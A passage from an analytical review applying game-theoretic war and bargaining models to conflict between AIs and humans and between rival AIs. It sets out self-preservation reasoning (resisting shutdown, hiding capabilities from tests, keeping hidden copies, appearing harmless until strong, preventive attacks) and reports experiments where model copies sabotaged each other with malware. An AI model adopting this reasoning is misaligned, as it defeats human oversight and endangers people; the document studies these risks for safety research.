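Saklakov also relies on Turner and colleagues for the claim that almost every goal gives an AI a reason to avoid shutdown, but their theorem is weaker than that, as the fork example showed.

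### What a deal could offer

The standard model of bargaining under threat comes from the study of war between states. The political scientist James Fearon set it out in 1995 to explain why rational opponents ever fight. War destroys things both sides want, so both would do better to agree, without fighting, on a division that reflects each side's chance of winning.

Suppose an AI and its human rivals dispute something worth 1 in total. The AI would win a war with probability 0.6, the winner would take everything, and each side would lose 0.1 from the fighting itself. The AI can then expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, and the humans can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The AI prefers any share above 0.5 to fighting, and the humans prefer any deal that gives the AI less than 0.7. The bargaining range, the set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting, therefore gives the AI between 0.5 and 0.7.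 It is 0.2 wide because a deal saves the 0.2 that the two sides would together lose by fighting.

When we apply the attack rule, we therefore have to work out v from the best deal the other side would offer, which may be much better than the present arrangement. If the AI currently has 0.3, the rule seems to recommend war, which is worth 0.5 to the AI. But humans who expect an attack would rather offer the AI 0.55 and keep 0.45 for themselves than fight for an expected 0.3.

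Now suppose the AI would win with probability 0.99 and each side would lose only 0.01 from the fighting itself. The AI can expect 0.98 from war and the humans nothing, so every deal in the range gives the AI between 0.98 and 1. Peace is still better for both sides, but the humans keep at most 2 per cent. Whether they could live on that depends on what they are dividing with the AI. Two per cent of Earth's farmland would feed few people, while 2 per cent of the Sun's output is far more energy than humanity uses.

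The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies a slightly different version of the model to AIs. In his version, war destroys a fraction of the resources and the winner takes what remains. If each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the resources, each can expect to get 40% of the original total by fighting, so any split between 40:60 and 60:40 is better for both. He limits his analysis to AIs roughly as powerful as humanity. He thinks strategic models are of little use for understanding much stronger AIs, just as they don't apply to people who step on ant-hills, because the stronger side loses less from conflict as the gap in power widens.

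Even when a bargaining range exists, the two sides may fail to reach a deal. They may disagree about who would win a fight, or be unable to divide what they both want. They may also face a commitment problem, in which one side would later gain by breaking the deal, especially if it expects to grow stronger.

### Disagreement about who would win

Suppose war would again cost each side 0.1, but the AI thinks it would win with probability 0.8 and the humans put its chances at 0.4. The AI expects to get 0.7 by fighting, so it won't accept less. The humans expect to get 0.5 by fighting, so they won't let the AI have more than 0.5, and no deal satisfies both. This happens whenever the AI's estimate of its own chances exceeds the humans' estimate by more than the combined cost of war. If fighting cost each side only 0.01, a disagreement of three percentage points would be enough.

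The AI and the humans can't simply compare their evidence, because each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and each has a reason to mislead. The AI gets a better deal if the humans think it is strong, so they have little reason to believe it when it claims to be. It could prove its strength by showing them a flaw in their computer networks that it plans to exploit, but then they would fix the flaw.

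Goldstein argues that such failures of information are unusually likely between humans and AIs. Tests of AI capabilities are a poor guide to military strength, since nobody knows how to turn a score on multiple-choice questions into a chance of winning a war. Humans and AIs have never fought a war, and one might be fought over data and networks, with weapons that affect only one side, such as a virus that harms people but not computers. Humans also understand little of how AIs work internally, and AIs sometimes behave unpredictably in new situations and may make decisions far faster than people can.

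Goldstein points out that these difficulties don't by themselves produce a disagreement. If both sides were equally unsure, they might agree that each had an even chance. So he gives further reasons to expect their estimates to differ. AIs and humans may analyse the same evidence in different ways. Many people doubt that AIs could ever be independent agents, so they might take victory for granted and see no reason to negotiate. And bluffing may work better than usual when so little is known about one side's abilities. These are guesses about a situation that nobody has observed, but some of the difficulties he lists would clearly affect the two sides unequally. For example, humans' poor understanding of how an AI works would make it harder for them to predict the AI, but not for the AI to predict them.

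An AI might also have a reason to look weaker than it is. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, considers a case in which humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. He assumes that such AIs are not too common, that capability and alignment are independent, and that an AI loses less by hiding its capability than it can expect to gain by continuing to run. In every equilibrium of the kind he studies, all the highly capable AIs hide their abilities, including the well-aligned ones. Testing then fails to reveal which AIs are capable, and catching an AI hiding its abilities wouldn't show that its goals were bad. Humans who underestimated an AI for this reason would probably also offer it too little in a negotiation.

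Based on his diagnosis, Goldstein proposes improving measurements of the abilities that matter in a conflict, running war games that include AIs, doing more research into how AIs work internally, and building AIs that weigh evidence the way humans do.

### Stakes that cannot be divided

Fearon's model also assumes that the parties can divide the prize wherever they like. This is harder to believe when the dispute is about an off switch, which either works or doesn't. Suppose the switch is all that is at stake, with the same chances and costs as in the first example. Each side would rather fight than let the other have the switch, because conceding it is worth 0, while fighting is worth 0.5 to the AI and 0.3 to the humans.

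The parties could get around this in several ways. The humans might keep the switch and compensate the AI with computers and electricity, although these would be worth little to an AI that expected to be switched off soon. They could divide control of the switch by agreeing on when the operators may use it, for example only with a court's permission. Or they could draw lots. A draw that gave the AI the switch with probability 0.6 would be worth 0.6 to the AI and 0.4 to the humans, which is better for both than war. But the side that lost the draw would have nothing, so it would want to fight unless someone could enforce the result.

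Goldstein discusses two disputes of this kind, one over off switches and the other over whether an AI may improve itself. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement. Any concession would change who would win the next dispute, so he treats both cases as shifts in power rather than as disputes over indivisible stakes.

### Limits on a war that has begun

If the parties fail to avoid war by bargaining, they can still bargain over how they fight it. In Goldstein's example, each gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one fights a limited war, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each side does best by fighting the kind of war it expects the other to fight, so the outcome depends on those expectations.

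Human enemies have often limited wars without an explicit agreement. Goldstein follows the economist Thomas Schelling, who explained this by focal points. These are conspicuous lines that each side expects the other to respect, such as a river, a national border or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. Many work because both sides have something similar to lose. For example, an army may spare the enemy's cities in the hope that the enemy will spare its own.

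Goldstein worries that humans and AIs would have few such lines. AIs may have no civilians, cities or territory, and if their data centres are in human cities, humans could hardly attack them without killing their own people. He suggests giving AIs a territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that a conflict could be about its borders. He also revives a 1955 proposal by Leo Szilard to publish "price lists" of retaliation, which might match each human city with a cluster of computers. These limits could determine whether an AI that won a war subdued or destroyed humanity.

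### A game in which both sides attack

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib reach a bleaker result with a simpler model. They start from current law, under which a company owns the AIs it makes and may delete or retrain them whenever it likes. A company whose AI shares 40 per cent of its goals would gain by replacing it with one that shares 80 per cent. An AI able to plan would foresee this and resist, and the authorities would side with the company. The AI would therefore have a reason to disable humans in general, since disabling only its owner would provoke everyone else.

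Each side can attack the other or ignore it. An attack by humans can mean shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking complete control of it, so it need not be violent. The table gives the AI's payoff first and the humans' second.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI ignores the humans | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If the humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by ignoring them. If the humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Whatever the humans do, the AI does better by attacking, and the same is true for the humans. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the best-known model of how rational parties can fail to cooperate.

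The payoffs rest on four assumptions: a successful attacker gains the resources the other side would have used, attacks destroy some of what the parties want, attacking is better than waiting and defending, and a war in which both attack destroys more than a one-sided attack. In Fearon's model, the parties could agree on a division that both preferred to war. Here they have no way to enforce such an agreement, so each has to worry about a surprise attack.

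The result depends heavily on the payoff from a surprise attack. If it were 2,500 instead of 5,000, neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent, and peace would be stable as long as each side expected it to last. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit better. They choose the prisoner's dilemma because it is the most familiar model and the hardest to escape. That choice is sensible for testing a remedy, but it gives little reason to think that humans and AIs will actually face a prisoner's dilemma.

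### Trade as a reason for peace

One possible remedy is to give AIs a legal right not to be deleted or retrained. Salib and Goldstein model this right as a penalty that makes humans treat AIs less harshly. Humans still make the AI work mostly for them, but it now gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by fighting, so it obeys, and the humans get 3,500.

This works only for some payoffs. Suppose a one-sided attack in the original game had brought in 3,999 instead of 5,000. The humans would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to keep it from fighting, which would leave them with less than 2,999. They would do better to leave it alone, which brings them 3,000, but then the AI would attack. No transfer is both large enough for the AI and small enough for the humans. The right also requires humans to give something up every day, and an AI might expect them to abolish it once that suited them.

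Salib and Goldstein prefer to give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. At present humans own all the computers. An AI with these rights could design a vaccine in exchange for computing time and use that time for its own goal. Both sides would gain, so humans would have less reason to take the rights away. A court could make either party pay if it broke the contract.

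Salib and Goldstein think a contract in which the two sides promise not to attack each other would be worthless, because a side that broke it and won the war would also have destroyed or captured the courts. But small contracts are enforceable, and there could be billions of them. A side that destroyed its trading partner would lose the gains from every future sale.

Suppose lasting peace added more than 2,000 in gains from trade to each side's payoff in the table. Peace would then be worth more than 5,000 to each side, and neither would gain by attacking a peaceful partner. But if nothing else changed, mutual attack would also remain stable, because a side under attack would still get 1,000 by fighting and 0 by ignoring the attack. Each side would therefore still need to expect the other to keep the peace.

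### An AI that needs nothing from humans

One objection is that an AI able to take everything need not trade, a point Benson-Tilsen and Soares make about the agent in their model. Salib and Goldstein concede that the most powerful AIs may need nothing from humans and have nothing to fear from attacking them, and they limit their proposal to moderately powerful AIs.

They argue that this category may be larger than it seems because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can do both research and bookkeeping better than any human. Every hour it spends on bookkeeping is an hour it can't spend on research, so it may gain by paying a human to keep the books. Humans could therefore be useful even to AIs that are better than them at everything.

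But comparative advantage shows only that trading with humans can be better than ignoring them. An AI able to take their land and electricity would compare the gains from trade with what it could do with those resources itself. Mohseni cites the economics writer Noah Smith, who thinks most people may still have well-paid work when AIs are better at every task, but makes an exception if energy can be turned into more computers. Starving humans to make more AI could then be profitable.

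### How much humans could keep

Mohseni uses a model to quantify this comparison. He asks when a deal with an AI would leave humans better off than they were before AI, which is a much higher standard than survival. In the model, the parties divide a fixed stock of resources, and AI technology makes each unit more productive for humans. If it makes resources ten times as productive, humans need to keep a tenth of them to be as well off as before.

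An AI that didn't care about humans at all would give them no more of its output than it would lose without their help. If θ is its independence, the fraction of its output that it could produce without human help, then this limit is 1 − θ. If humans need a tenth of the output, trade can leave both sides better off only if the AI would lose more than a tenth without them. (This assumes that a tenth is also enough to keep human workers and institutions going.) The AI's capability doesn't appear in this condition, because a more capable AI produces more both with human help and without it.

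Humans have a second source of leverage, which is the damage they could do if negotiations failed. Let γ now stand for that damage, as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources, and let x be the share humans need. An AI that doesn't care about them will leave them better off than before only if

x < 1 − θ + γ.

Fearon's model has a similar limit. In the example with the strong AI, the humans could keep at most 0.02: 0.01 for the AI's chance of losing and 0.01 for the damage it would suffer by fighting. An AI that needs no help and has little to lose from a fight has little reason to offer anything.

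Even an AI that depends entirely on humans may give them little in return. Suppose it must leave them a twentieth of the resources to keep them working, which is half of what they need to live as well as before. If the AI had nearly all the bargaining power, and humans would be even worse off without a deal, they would accept the twentieth. Competition among humans also weakens their position. If the AI can get what it needs from any one of several identical groups, each group gets only what it would have had without a deal. An alliance that controlled the supply could demand more.

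Once the AI is fully independent and humans can't hurt it, it will leave them enough only if it cares about them. Mohseni measures this by α, the weight the AI gives to human welfare, with the remaining 1 − α going to its own goal. He proves that the weight needed is at least

κx/(κx + b),

where κ is the AI's output per unit of resources and b is human welfare before AI, which is about 0.63 in the version he uses for calculations. With x at a tenth, α has to be at least 0.14 when κ is 1, 0.61 when κ is 10 and 0.94 when κ is 100. The exact figures depend on the units in which we measure the two payoffs. But if x stays the same as κ grows, the required weight approaches 1, so the AI would have to care about almost nothing except humans.

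Mohseni acknowledges that the model doesn't establish the assumptions behind this pessimism. He assumes that as AIs become more capable, they need humans less, have more bargaining power and lose a smaller share of their output in a conflict, while humans have more to lose. If new kinds of work that only humans can do keep appearing, the first assumption fails and trade may continue to protect humans.

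The claim that the AI must care almost exclusively about humans also requires its goal to be insatiable, so that extra resources become ever more valuable for that goal relative to their value to humans. If technology made resources more productive for humans as fast as it made the AI more capable, humans would need only a hundredth as many resources when κ was 100, and the minimum α would still be 0.61. Mohseni doubts that this could continue indefinitely, because people need some land, food and energy however good their technology is.

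He also considers what happens when there are many AIs and those that keep more resources multiply faster. Suppose well-aligned AIs leave humans a tenth of their resources and selfish ones leave nothing. If monitors catch half of the selfish AIs and confiscate 15 per cent of their resources, selfish AIs lose 7.5 per cent on average but keep the 10 per cent they would otherwise have left to humans, so they spread. They would die out if the monitors confiscated 30 per cent. This result assumes that AIs multiply in proportion to their resources, and developers could change it by choosing which AIs to copy on other grounds.

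Mohseni finds that even a peaceful bargain with an AI can leave humans worse off than they were before AI. Matthew Barnett, he says, holds the opposite view, that an AI with no need for humans has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that humans would be no worse off if the AI could get everything it wanted without taking any of their resources. But he expects an AI with an insatiable goal to want those resources too. It might not have to fight for them, because it could outbid humans for land, energy and materials.

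## Shifts in power and the incentive to strike first

An AI that accepts a deal today can expect an equally good one tomorrow as long as the balance of power stays the same, but not if a rival is growing stronger. For example, the laboratory that can't hurt the paperclip AI today might soon finish a staple AI able to win a war. The paperclip AI may therefore want to attack now, while winning is still easy.

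Political scientists call this a preventive attack. A pre-emptive attack, by contrast, is aimed at an enemy that seems about to strike.

### Why the rival's promises are worthless

Fearon listed shifts in power among his explanations of war, and Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) works out how large a shift has to be to cause a war. In the model, two sides divide a benefit that renews every period. They can agree on how to divide the current period's benefit, but nobody can enforce an agreement about later periods. Either side can go to war, which destroys some of the benefit but permanently settles who gets the rest.

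In a two-period version, the paperclip AI and the staple AI dispute resources worth 1 in each period. Whoever wins a war takes everything from then on, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. In the first period, the paperclip AI would win with probability 0.8, so it can expect 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 from attacking. The staple AI can expect 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3. As before, the bargaining range is 0.2 wide.

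Now suppose the staple AI is improving so fast that the paperclip AI's chance of winning will fall to 0.3 in the second period. To prevent a war, the staple AI can hand over everything in the first period, which is worth 1. In the second period it could expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from a war, so it will let the paperclip AI have at most 0.4. If it can dictate the terms by then, it will offer only 0.2, which is what the paperclip AI could expect from fighting. So even with the largest possible concession in the first period, waiting is worth only 1.2 to 1.4 to the paperclip AI, and it attacks because attacking now is worth more.

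If the paperclip AI's chance of winning falls only to 0.7, the staple AI would expect just 0.2 from a war in the second period, and the paperclip AI would get between 0.6 and 0.8 in that period. Waiting can then be worth 1.6 or more to the paperclip AI, compared with the 1.5 it expects from immediate war, so a deal exists. For example, the staple AI could give up 0.9 in the first period and 0.6 in the second. The paperclip AI would get the same 1.5 as from immediate war, and the staple AI would keep 0.5 instead of the 0.3 it expects from fighting. If the staple AI gave up slightly more than 0.9 in the first period, the paperclip AI would strictly prefer peace.

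| Paperclip AI's chance of winning next period | Value of attacking now | Value of waiting, after the largest concession today | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 to 1.4 | War |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 to 1.6 | Depends on who will have the bargaining power later |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.6 to 1.8 | A deal exists |

In the first case, the staple AI could make a better offer by promising the paperclip AI 0.6 in the second period on top of everything in the first. The paperclip AI would get 1.6 and the staple AI 0.4, so both would do better than in a war. But once the second period arrives, the staple AI can get 0.6 by fighting and has no reason to settle for 0.4. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes the same problem between states. Both sides would prefer a guarantee to a war, but both know that the guarantee will be worthless once the rising state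 is dominant.

Neither AI in this example is mistaken about the odds, so better information would not prevent the war and might even cause one. Powell points out that Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for much of the 1930s and made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. As it learned more, it became more confident that it would rather fight him than give him what he wanted. The better measurements of AI capabilities that Goldstein recommends could also show an AI that a rival is about to overtake it.

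### How large the shift has to be

In Powell's general condition, the sides fight if

δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

M₁(t) is what the rising side can secure by fighting in period t, and M₂(t) is the same for the declining side. B is the total value to be divided, and δ discounts payoffs that come a period later. The left side measures how much the rising side gains in power, and the right side is what both sides save by not fighting. In the example without discounting, what the staple AI can secure by fighting rises by 0.3, from 0.3 to 0.6, while the two sides save only 0.2 by not fighting.

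For a dispute with no final period, Powell gives a simpler rule. If war destroys a fraction d of everything and the rising side's chance of winning goes up once by Δ, sufficiently patient sides fight when

Δ(1 − d) > d.

If war would destroy a fifth of the resources, the shift in power has to exceed 25 percentage points to create a reason to attack. If it would destroy 1 per cent, a shift of just over one percentage point is enough. An AI that could disable a rival in an afternoon without damaging the factories would therefore have a reason to attack even if it expected its power to decline only very slightly.

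Power can also shift because one side holds back from attacking. Suppose two AIs are evenly matched, but whichever strikes first wins with probability 0.65, and war destroys a fifth of the resources. Striking first is then worth 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 of the original resources to each AI. Two shares of 0.52 add up to more than the total, so every division leaves at least one AI better off attacking. Powell treats this as another case of the same problem, because an AI that negotiates gives its rival the chance to strike first.

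Concessions can also shift power, since territory makes a state stronger and computing power would make an AI stronger. Powell discusses a model of Fearon's in which the sides bargain over sources of power like these and never fight, as long as each small concession changes the balance only a little. They may fight if a concession causes a jump, as surrendering a mountain pass might. If war destroys a fifth of the benefits, fighting is certain only when the jump is at least 25 percentage points. Humans could give an AI more computers gradually, but it would be harder to hand over control of its off switch in small steps.

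In a later handbook chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell calls the importance of shifting power as a cause of conflict an open question. He grants that the condition seems to require a very large shift, and a side that sees itself falling behind can often spend more on arms to make up some of the loss. The strongest statistical evidence he cites comes from American state politics, where parties that expect to lose power make their policies harder to reverse. He admits that this evidence has limited relevance where institutions are weak.

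He also notes that outsiders can help. The staple AI has only 1 to give away in the first period, which is too little to prevent war. If someone lent it a little over 0.3 against its later income, it could pay the paperclip AI enough to make war unattractive. The lender would need a way to collect the debt from a staple AI that had by then become very powerful.

### A competing AI that improves faster

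In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the pseudonymous A. Nobody claims that war between AIs is close to inevitable. In this scenario, an AI would see that any rival could betray it later, so it would destroy the rival in a single surprise attack, perhaps within seconds. Humans would notice only that an advanced system had stopped working. A. Nobody also argues that AIs would fight one another before they turned on humans, because a cyberattack on a few data centres is much easier than hunting down billions of people.

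The essay accepts that AIs might cooperate, but claims that a single "hunter-killer" AI would force all the others to attack as well. This doesn't follow, because if one AI is known to attack everyone, the others have a strong reason to join forces against it and little reason to attack each other while it is still around. The essay assigns no values to losses or probabilities, so it can't show when the paperclip AI would attack and when it would make a deal.

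The essay does identify a real difficulty for the attacker. A capable AI would keep backups, and an attack that missed one could leave an enemy with a strong reason to retaliate. According to the essay, the attacker would therefore wait until it had found them all. But a rival that is improving faster than the attacker might become too strong to attack before the search is over.

### Humans who could build another superintelligence

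Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would have a reason to act against humanity even if humans were no match for it, because humans might still build an AI that could compete with it. The ASI would prefer to prevent this, since it might have to share the universe's resources with the competitor or might not survive. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "an urgent goal, with a deadline that the ASI doesn't control", and think it might push a young AI to act prematurely.

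Under the attack rule from the previous section, an AI may attack even when it will probably lose, because it expects waiting to leave it worse off. Suppose an early AI has only a 30 per cent chance of defeating humanity and would lose 0.05 in the attempt. If it does nothing, it expects a stronger AI to appear next year and leave it with a tenth of what it wants. Attacking is worth 0.25 (0.3 minus 0.05) and waiting is worth 0.1, so it attacks. If humans stopped building stronger AIs and peace became worth 0.3, it would leave them alone. The stronger AI could easily come from the AI's own developer, which may plan to replace it with a new model that has a different goal.

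MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, makes the same argument in *The Problem*. MIRI thinks an AI will probably eliminate all its rivals for good if it has an easy way to do so. This claim covers only easy attacks, and people disagree about how easy an attack would be.

What the AI has to eliminate also matters. Yudkowsky and Soares say it could deal with future competitors by permanently removing humanity's ability to build them, or by becoming so strong that no new superintelligence could even slightly inconvenience it. They warn that the second may be impossible if defending against some attacks always takes significant resources. Neither strictly requires killing anyone. Advanced AI needs specialised chips from a small number of factories, so an AI that controlled those factories would remove much of the threat.

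But it would have to keep controlling them. Powell describes a separate cause of war that fits this situation. A state may prefer to fight if deterring an enemy forever costs more than trying to get rid of the threat. Suppose an AI spends 1 per cent of its output in each period on watching laboratories and chip factories, and discounts each later period by another 1 per cent. Guarding forever would then cost it one period's output in total. It would attack only if it expected an attack to cost less than that, after allowing for the chance of losing. An attack would probably cost far more if the AI still needed human workers.

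Animals sometimes tolerate a neighbour that could hurt them. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* gives the example of gelada monkeys, which let Ethiopian wolves roam among their young. The leading explanation is that the wolves keep other predators away, and the monkeys help the wolves find rodents. The comparison suggests that eliminating a threat may not be worthwhile when the threat is also useful. It is less reassuring once the AI no longer needs humans for anything.

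Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a coalition of superintelligences would have the same objection to newcomers as a single one, because its members would already have agreed on how to divide resources and each new member would want a share. Some people hope that several superintelligences would keep one another in check. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, such a balance of power could protect the AIs from each other while giving them a common reason to stop humans from building more.

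### Successors the AI cannot trust

An AI that improves itself faces a similar threat from the new versions it creates. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to want better versions of itself, but only as far as it can make sure they keep its preferences. If it gets this wrong, it will have created a more capable rival.

The paperclip AI might build a more capable successor despite the risk that the successor wouldn't keep its goal. Suppose the AI can make 1,000 paperclips as it is, while a successor would make 10,000 if it kept the goal and none if it didn't. Building the successor is worth more in expectation as long as the chance of keeping the goal is above 10 per cent, so a maximiser would build it even if it put that chance at only 20 per cent. It would have good reason to run tests first, but it would have the same problem that human developers have with AIs, because a successor with a different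 goal would have a reason to behave well until the tests were over.

The AI can avoid a threat from its own successor by not building one, but its competitors may keep improving. If the paperclip AI can improve itself without changing its goal, its chance of beating the staple AI might fall only from 0.8 to 0.7. If it doesn't risk improving itself, the chance might fall to 0.3, so it attacks while the chance is still 0.8. The paperclip AI therefore has more reason to attack its competitors early if it finds it hard to pass on its goal.

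The conflict could also be resolved more peacefully. An AI that can't trust its successors and fears that others will overtake it would benefit if everyone stopped building more capable AIs. Many humans who worry about AI want the same thing, though they and the AI would still disagree about whether it should keep control of its own off switch.

### Decisive strategic advantage

An AI's lead over a rival makes an attack attractive only if the lead is large enough to win. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a more demanding definition of decisive strategic advantage than usual, under which the holder can secure the outcomes it prefers "across all levers of power" and can keep that position indefinitely. An AI whose lead will last has no reason to hurry, because it can deal with a rival whenever the rival becomes a nuisance, though it might still want the rival's resources.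 The incentive for a preventive attack is strongest when an AI has a winning lead and expects to lose it.

Patell and Guest write about states and doubt that AI would give any state such an advantage. The state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to an acceptable level, which is difficult when its enemies have nuclear weapons. An AI might not mind losing cities, but until it had its own power stations and chip factories, it would depend on things that nuclear war could destroy.

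Whether one AI could get this far ahead depends partly on how fast it improves. MIRI compares a superintelligence to a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than humans, and so do about two hundred years of thinking every week. It concedes that experiments would slow them down, but expects them to find ways to need fewer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a 2023 survey of AI experts. More than half of them gave at least even odds that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before anyone can use them in a war.

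A fast AI also needs weapons that the other side can't survive. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that AI will provide them, for example through cyberattacks that completely disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, or "fog-of-war machines" that make battlefield information untrustworthy. Rendall and colleagues report worries that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that nothing gets through. Fearon thinks the enemy could defeat such efforts with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

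Hidden copies could deter AIs from striking each other first, as nuclear-armed submarines deter countries. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that one reason humans couldn't shut down an AI is that it might keep copies of itself where nobody would look, such as in a solar-powered trailer in the desert. If rival AIs all hid copies, none could be sure of destroying another in a single attack. But a hidden copy with little hardware would not be much of a threat at first, so an attacker might accept the risk and hunt for survivors later.

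Finally, the size of the gap between developers matters. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks that during a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". The value of a six-month lead depends on the pace of progress. If capability doubles every six months, the leader's AI is twice as capable as its competitor's, but if it doubles every month, the leader's AI is 64 times as capable. A gap that matters little in ordinary times could therefore become decisive if progress sped up, even if the laggard fell no further behind in months. Patell and Guest add that a small lead might also grow, because better AIs help their developer build the next ones.

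For the same reason, the gap between today's models is a poor guide to whether one AI will gain a decisive advantage. Comparing released models leaves out whatever developers are running internally. Goldstein considers test scores a poor guide to military strength, and they also don't measure how many copies of an AI each developer could run. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Others they cite think espionage could erase any lead, since a competitor that steals a model catches up at once.

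### When waiting is better

In Powell's model, the declining side has a reason to start a preventive war. An AI that is getting stronger relative to everyone else has a reason to wait. Suppose it has a 40 per cent chance of taking over today and would have a 60 per cent chance next year, with a 10 per cent risk that humans shut it down in the meantime. If it waits, its chance is 0.9 × 0.6 = 54 per cent. Attacking now gives it a better chance only if the risk of a shutdown is more than a third.

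When an AI is gaining power, humans are the declining side, so they have the incentive to strike first, and the AI has a reason to look harmless until they no longer can. Saklakov conjectures that a real AI with misaligned goals might act covertly for a long time before confronting anyone. MIRI expects a superintelligence to make itself "indispensable or undetectable" until it can strike decisively. If so, good behaviour by a growing AI is weak evidence of its plans. But the delay also gives humans more time to learn its goals and perhaps change them.

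An attack on one rival can also provoke others, which Powell's two-sided model leaves out. In the earlier case, where the paperclip AI's chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.3, a 30 per cent chance that humans would notice the attack and shut the winner down reduces the value of attacking to 0.8 × 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.02. Waiting can be worth at least 1.2, so the paperclip AI can accept a deal. A risk of about 19 per cent would be enough to make peace possible. Humans could therefore protect a weak AI from a strong one if they were reasonably good at detecting attacks and willing to punish them.

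A rival's growth may also be a choice. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Nuno Monteiro summarises an article in which he and Alexandre Debs argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investment rather than from unplanned economic growth. If everyone can see what a state is investing in, the state knows that a large build-up would provoke an attack, so it doesn't build up and peace prevails. Preventive war therefore requires uncertainty about what the state is doing.

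Training a more capable AI is an investment of this kind. If the paperclip AI could see exactly what the staple AI's developer was planning, the developer might hold back to avoid an attack. A large training run needs data centres, which others may be able to detect. A better algorithm could give its developer a similar advantage without any visible sign, so an AI might attack a rival that it wrongly suspected of having found one.

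### Can a rising rival show restraint?

Patell and Guest consider how the United States could reassure other countries if it were about to get much more powerful AI than they have. It would have to convince them that it would not use the AI to threaten their survival, even if it easily could. Patell and Guest discuss two main methods. The United States could send costly signals, which either show that it has no such intention or leave it worse off if it breaks its word. It could also offer what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make an attack very difficult or impossible.

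Costly signals run into the problem from Powell's model. Breaking a public promise would damage a government's reputation, but the gains from dominating the world could be much larger than that loss. An aggressive government could therefore make the same promise as a peaceful one, wait until it was strong enough and then attack. Patell and Guest add that intentions change. The next government might be more aggressive, and the present one might become more aggressive once it could dominate the world.

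Both difficulties would be at least as serious for AIs. An AI that has subdued everyone who might punish it for its past conduct has no use for a good reputation. Developers could also retrain an AI, or it could build a successor, and whether its promises were kept would then depend on a different agent's goals.

Patell and Guest still think restraint could work between states, because it doesn't have to remove every doubt. Suppose a country thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then use it against that country. The overall risk is 12.5 per cent. If the country would go to war only over a risk above 10 per cent, the United States only has to bring the last estimate below 40 per cent. If other countries expect to catch up,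 its restraint also needs to last only until they do.

The paperclip AI and the staple AI had no such doubts, so a little reassurance would not have prevented their war, but a foreclosure guarantee could have. The staple AI can expect only 0.3 from the war. If it limited its own growth, so that the paperclip AI's chance of winning fell only to 0.7, it could make a deal and keep 0.5 or slightly less. It would accept that limit, but the paperclip AI would have to be able to check it. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but they would find it much harder to establish that the software running on them had stopped improving.

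## How current AI agents treat agents in their way

The arguments so far concern an idealised agent that works out the best way to achieve its goal. Today's AI agents are language models that developers have connected to tools such as email or a command line. A language model is a program that learns to predict text from enormous amounts of human writing. Researchers have started testing these agents in situations where another agent obstructs them or someone plans to replace them, and in several of these experiments the AIs resisted.

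That doesn't yet confirm the argument, because an AI could attack an obstructive agent for very different reasons:

- It may be protecting a lasting goal, which it has regardless of its instructions and would go on pursuing after the task was over.
- It may be finishing an assigned task, and treating the other agent like any other obstacle.
- It may be playing a game that someone told it to win.
- It may be acting out a familiar story. Human writing is full of treacherous rivals and of machines that won't let anyone switch them off, and a language model can continue such a story without wanting anything.

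Omohundro and Bostrom describe an agent with a lasting goal. An agent that only has a task to finish also has a reason to remove obstacles, but it loses that reason when its operator cancels the task. If an AI was playing a game or acting out a story, we can infer less from its behaviour about what it would do elsewhere, though the damage could be just as bad.

### Three copies of one model

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports one of the most direct tests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told three copies of the same model to translate the same piece of software, on the same machine, each into a different programming language. At first, none of the copies knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model it tested. It based the design on something it had seen happen in real use.

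Every model quickly assumed that someone was obstructing it on purpose. The agents used increasingly aggressive malicious software to sabotage one another's work and protect their own, and some made their sabotage look like another agent's.

Anthropic counted a conflict as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to continue, and by truce if all three agreed on how to end it. Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, reached a truce in 98 per cent of episodes. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or never ended, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. With Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models, most episodes ended within two hours.

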